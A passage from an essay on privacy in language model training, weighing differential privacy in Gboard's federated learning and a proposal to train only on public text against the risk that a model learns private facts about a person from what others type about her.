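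Brown and colleagues recommend training language models only on text explicitly written for public use. This would exclude leaked chats and private email, and it would prevent models from learning about Anna from her friends' keyboard data. It would also rule out training Gboard on what people actually type, which differs from public web text. The restriction would not fully protect Anna, because someone can write a public article about her without her consent.

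Defenders of DP can reply that it was never meant to be the only protection. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, present it as one of several, alongside keeping data on the phone and secure aggregation. Daly, Xiao and colleagues name four principles for such a system: collecting little data, anonymising the results, giving users transparency and control, and letting outsiders verify the process. DP mainly helps with anonymising the results. Users can opt out of training, and expiring keys limit how long the uploaded text stays readable.

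This reply is reasonable as long as developers say exactly whom and what their ε covers, but it answers only part of the objection. Most of these protections control who can see the training text, while Anna is worried about what the finished model might reveal. If enough people mention her illness, the model may learn it without breaking anyone's guarantee, and Anna cannot opt out on her friends' behalf. Removing sensitive details before training and blocking them in the model's output could reduce the risk, but both require someone to recognise which details are private.
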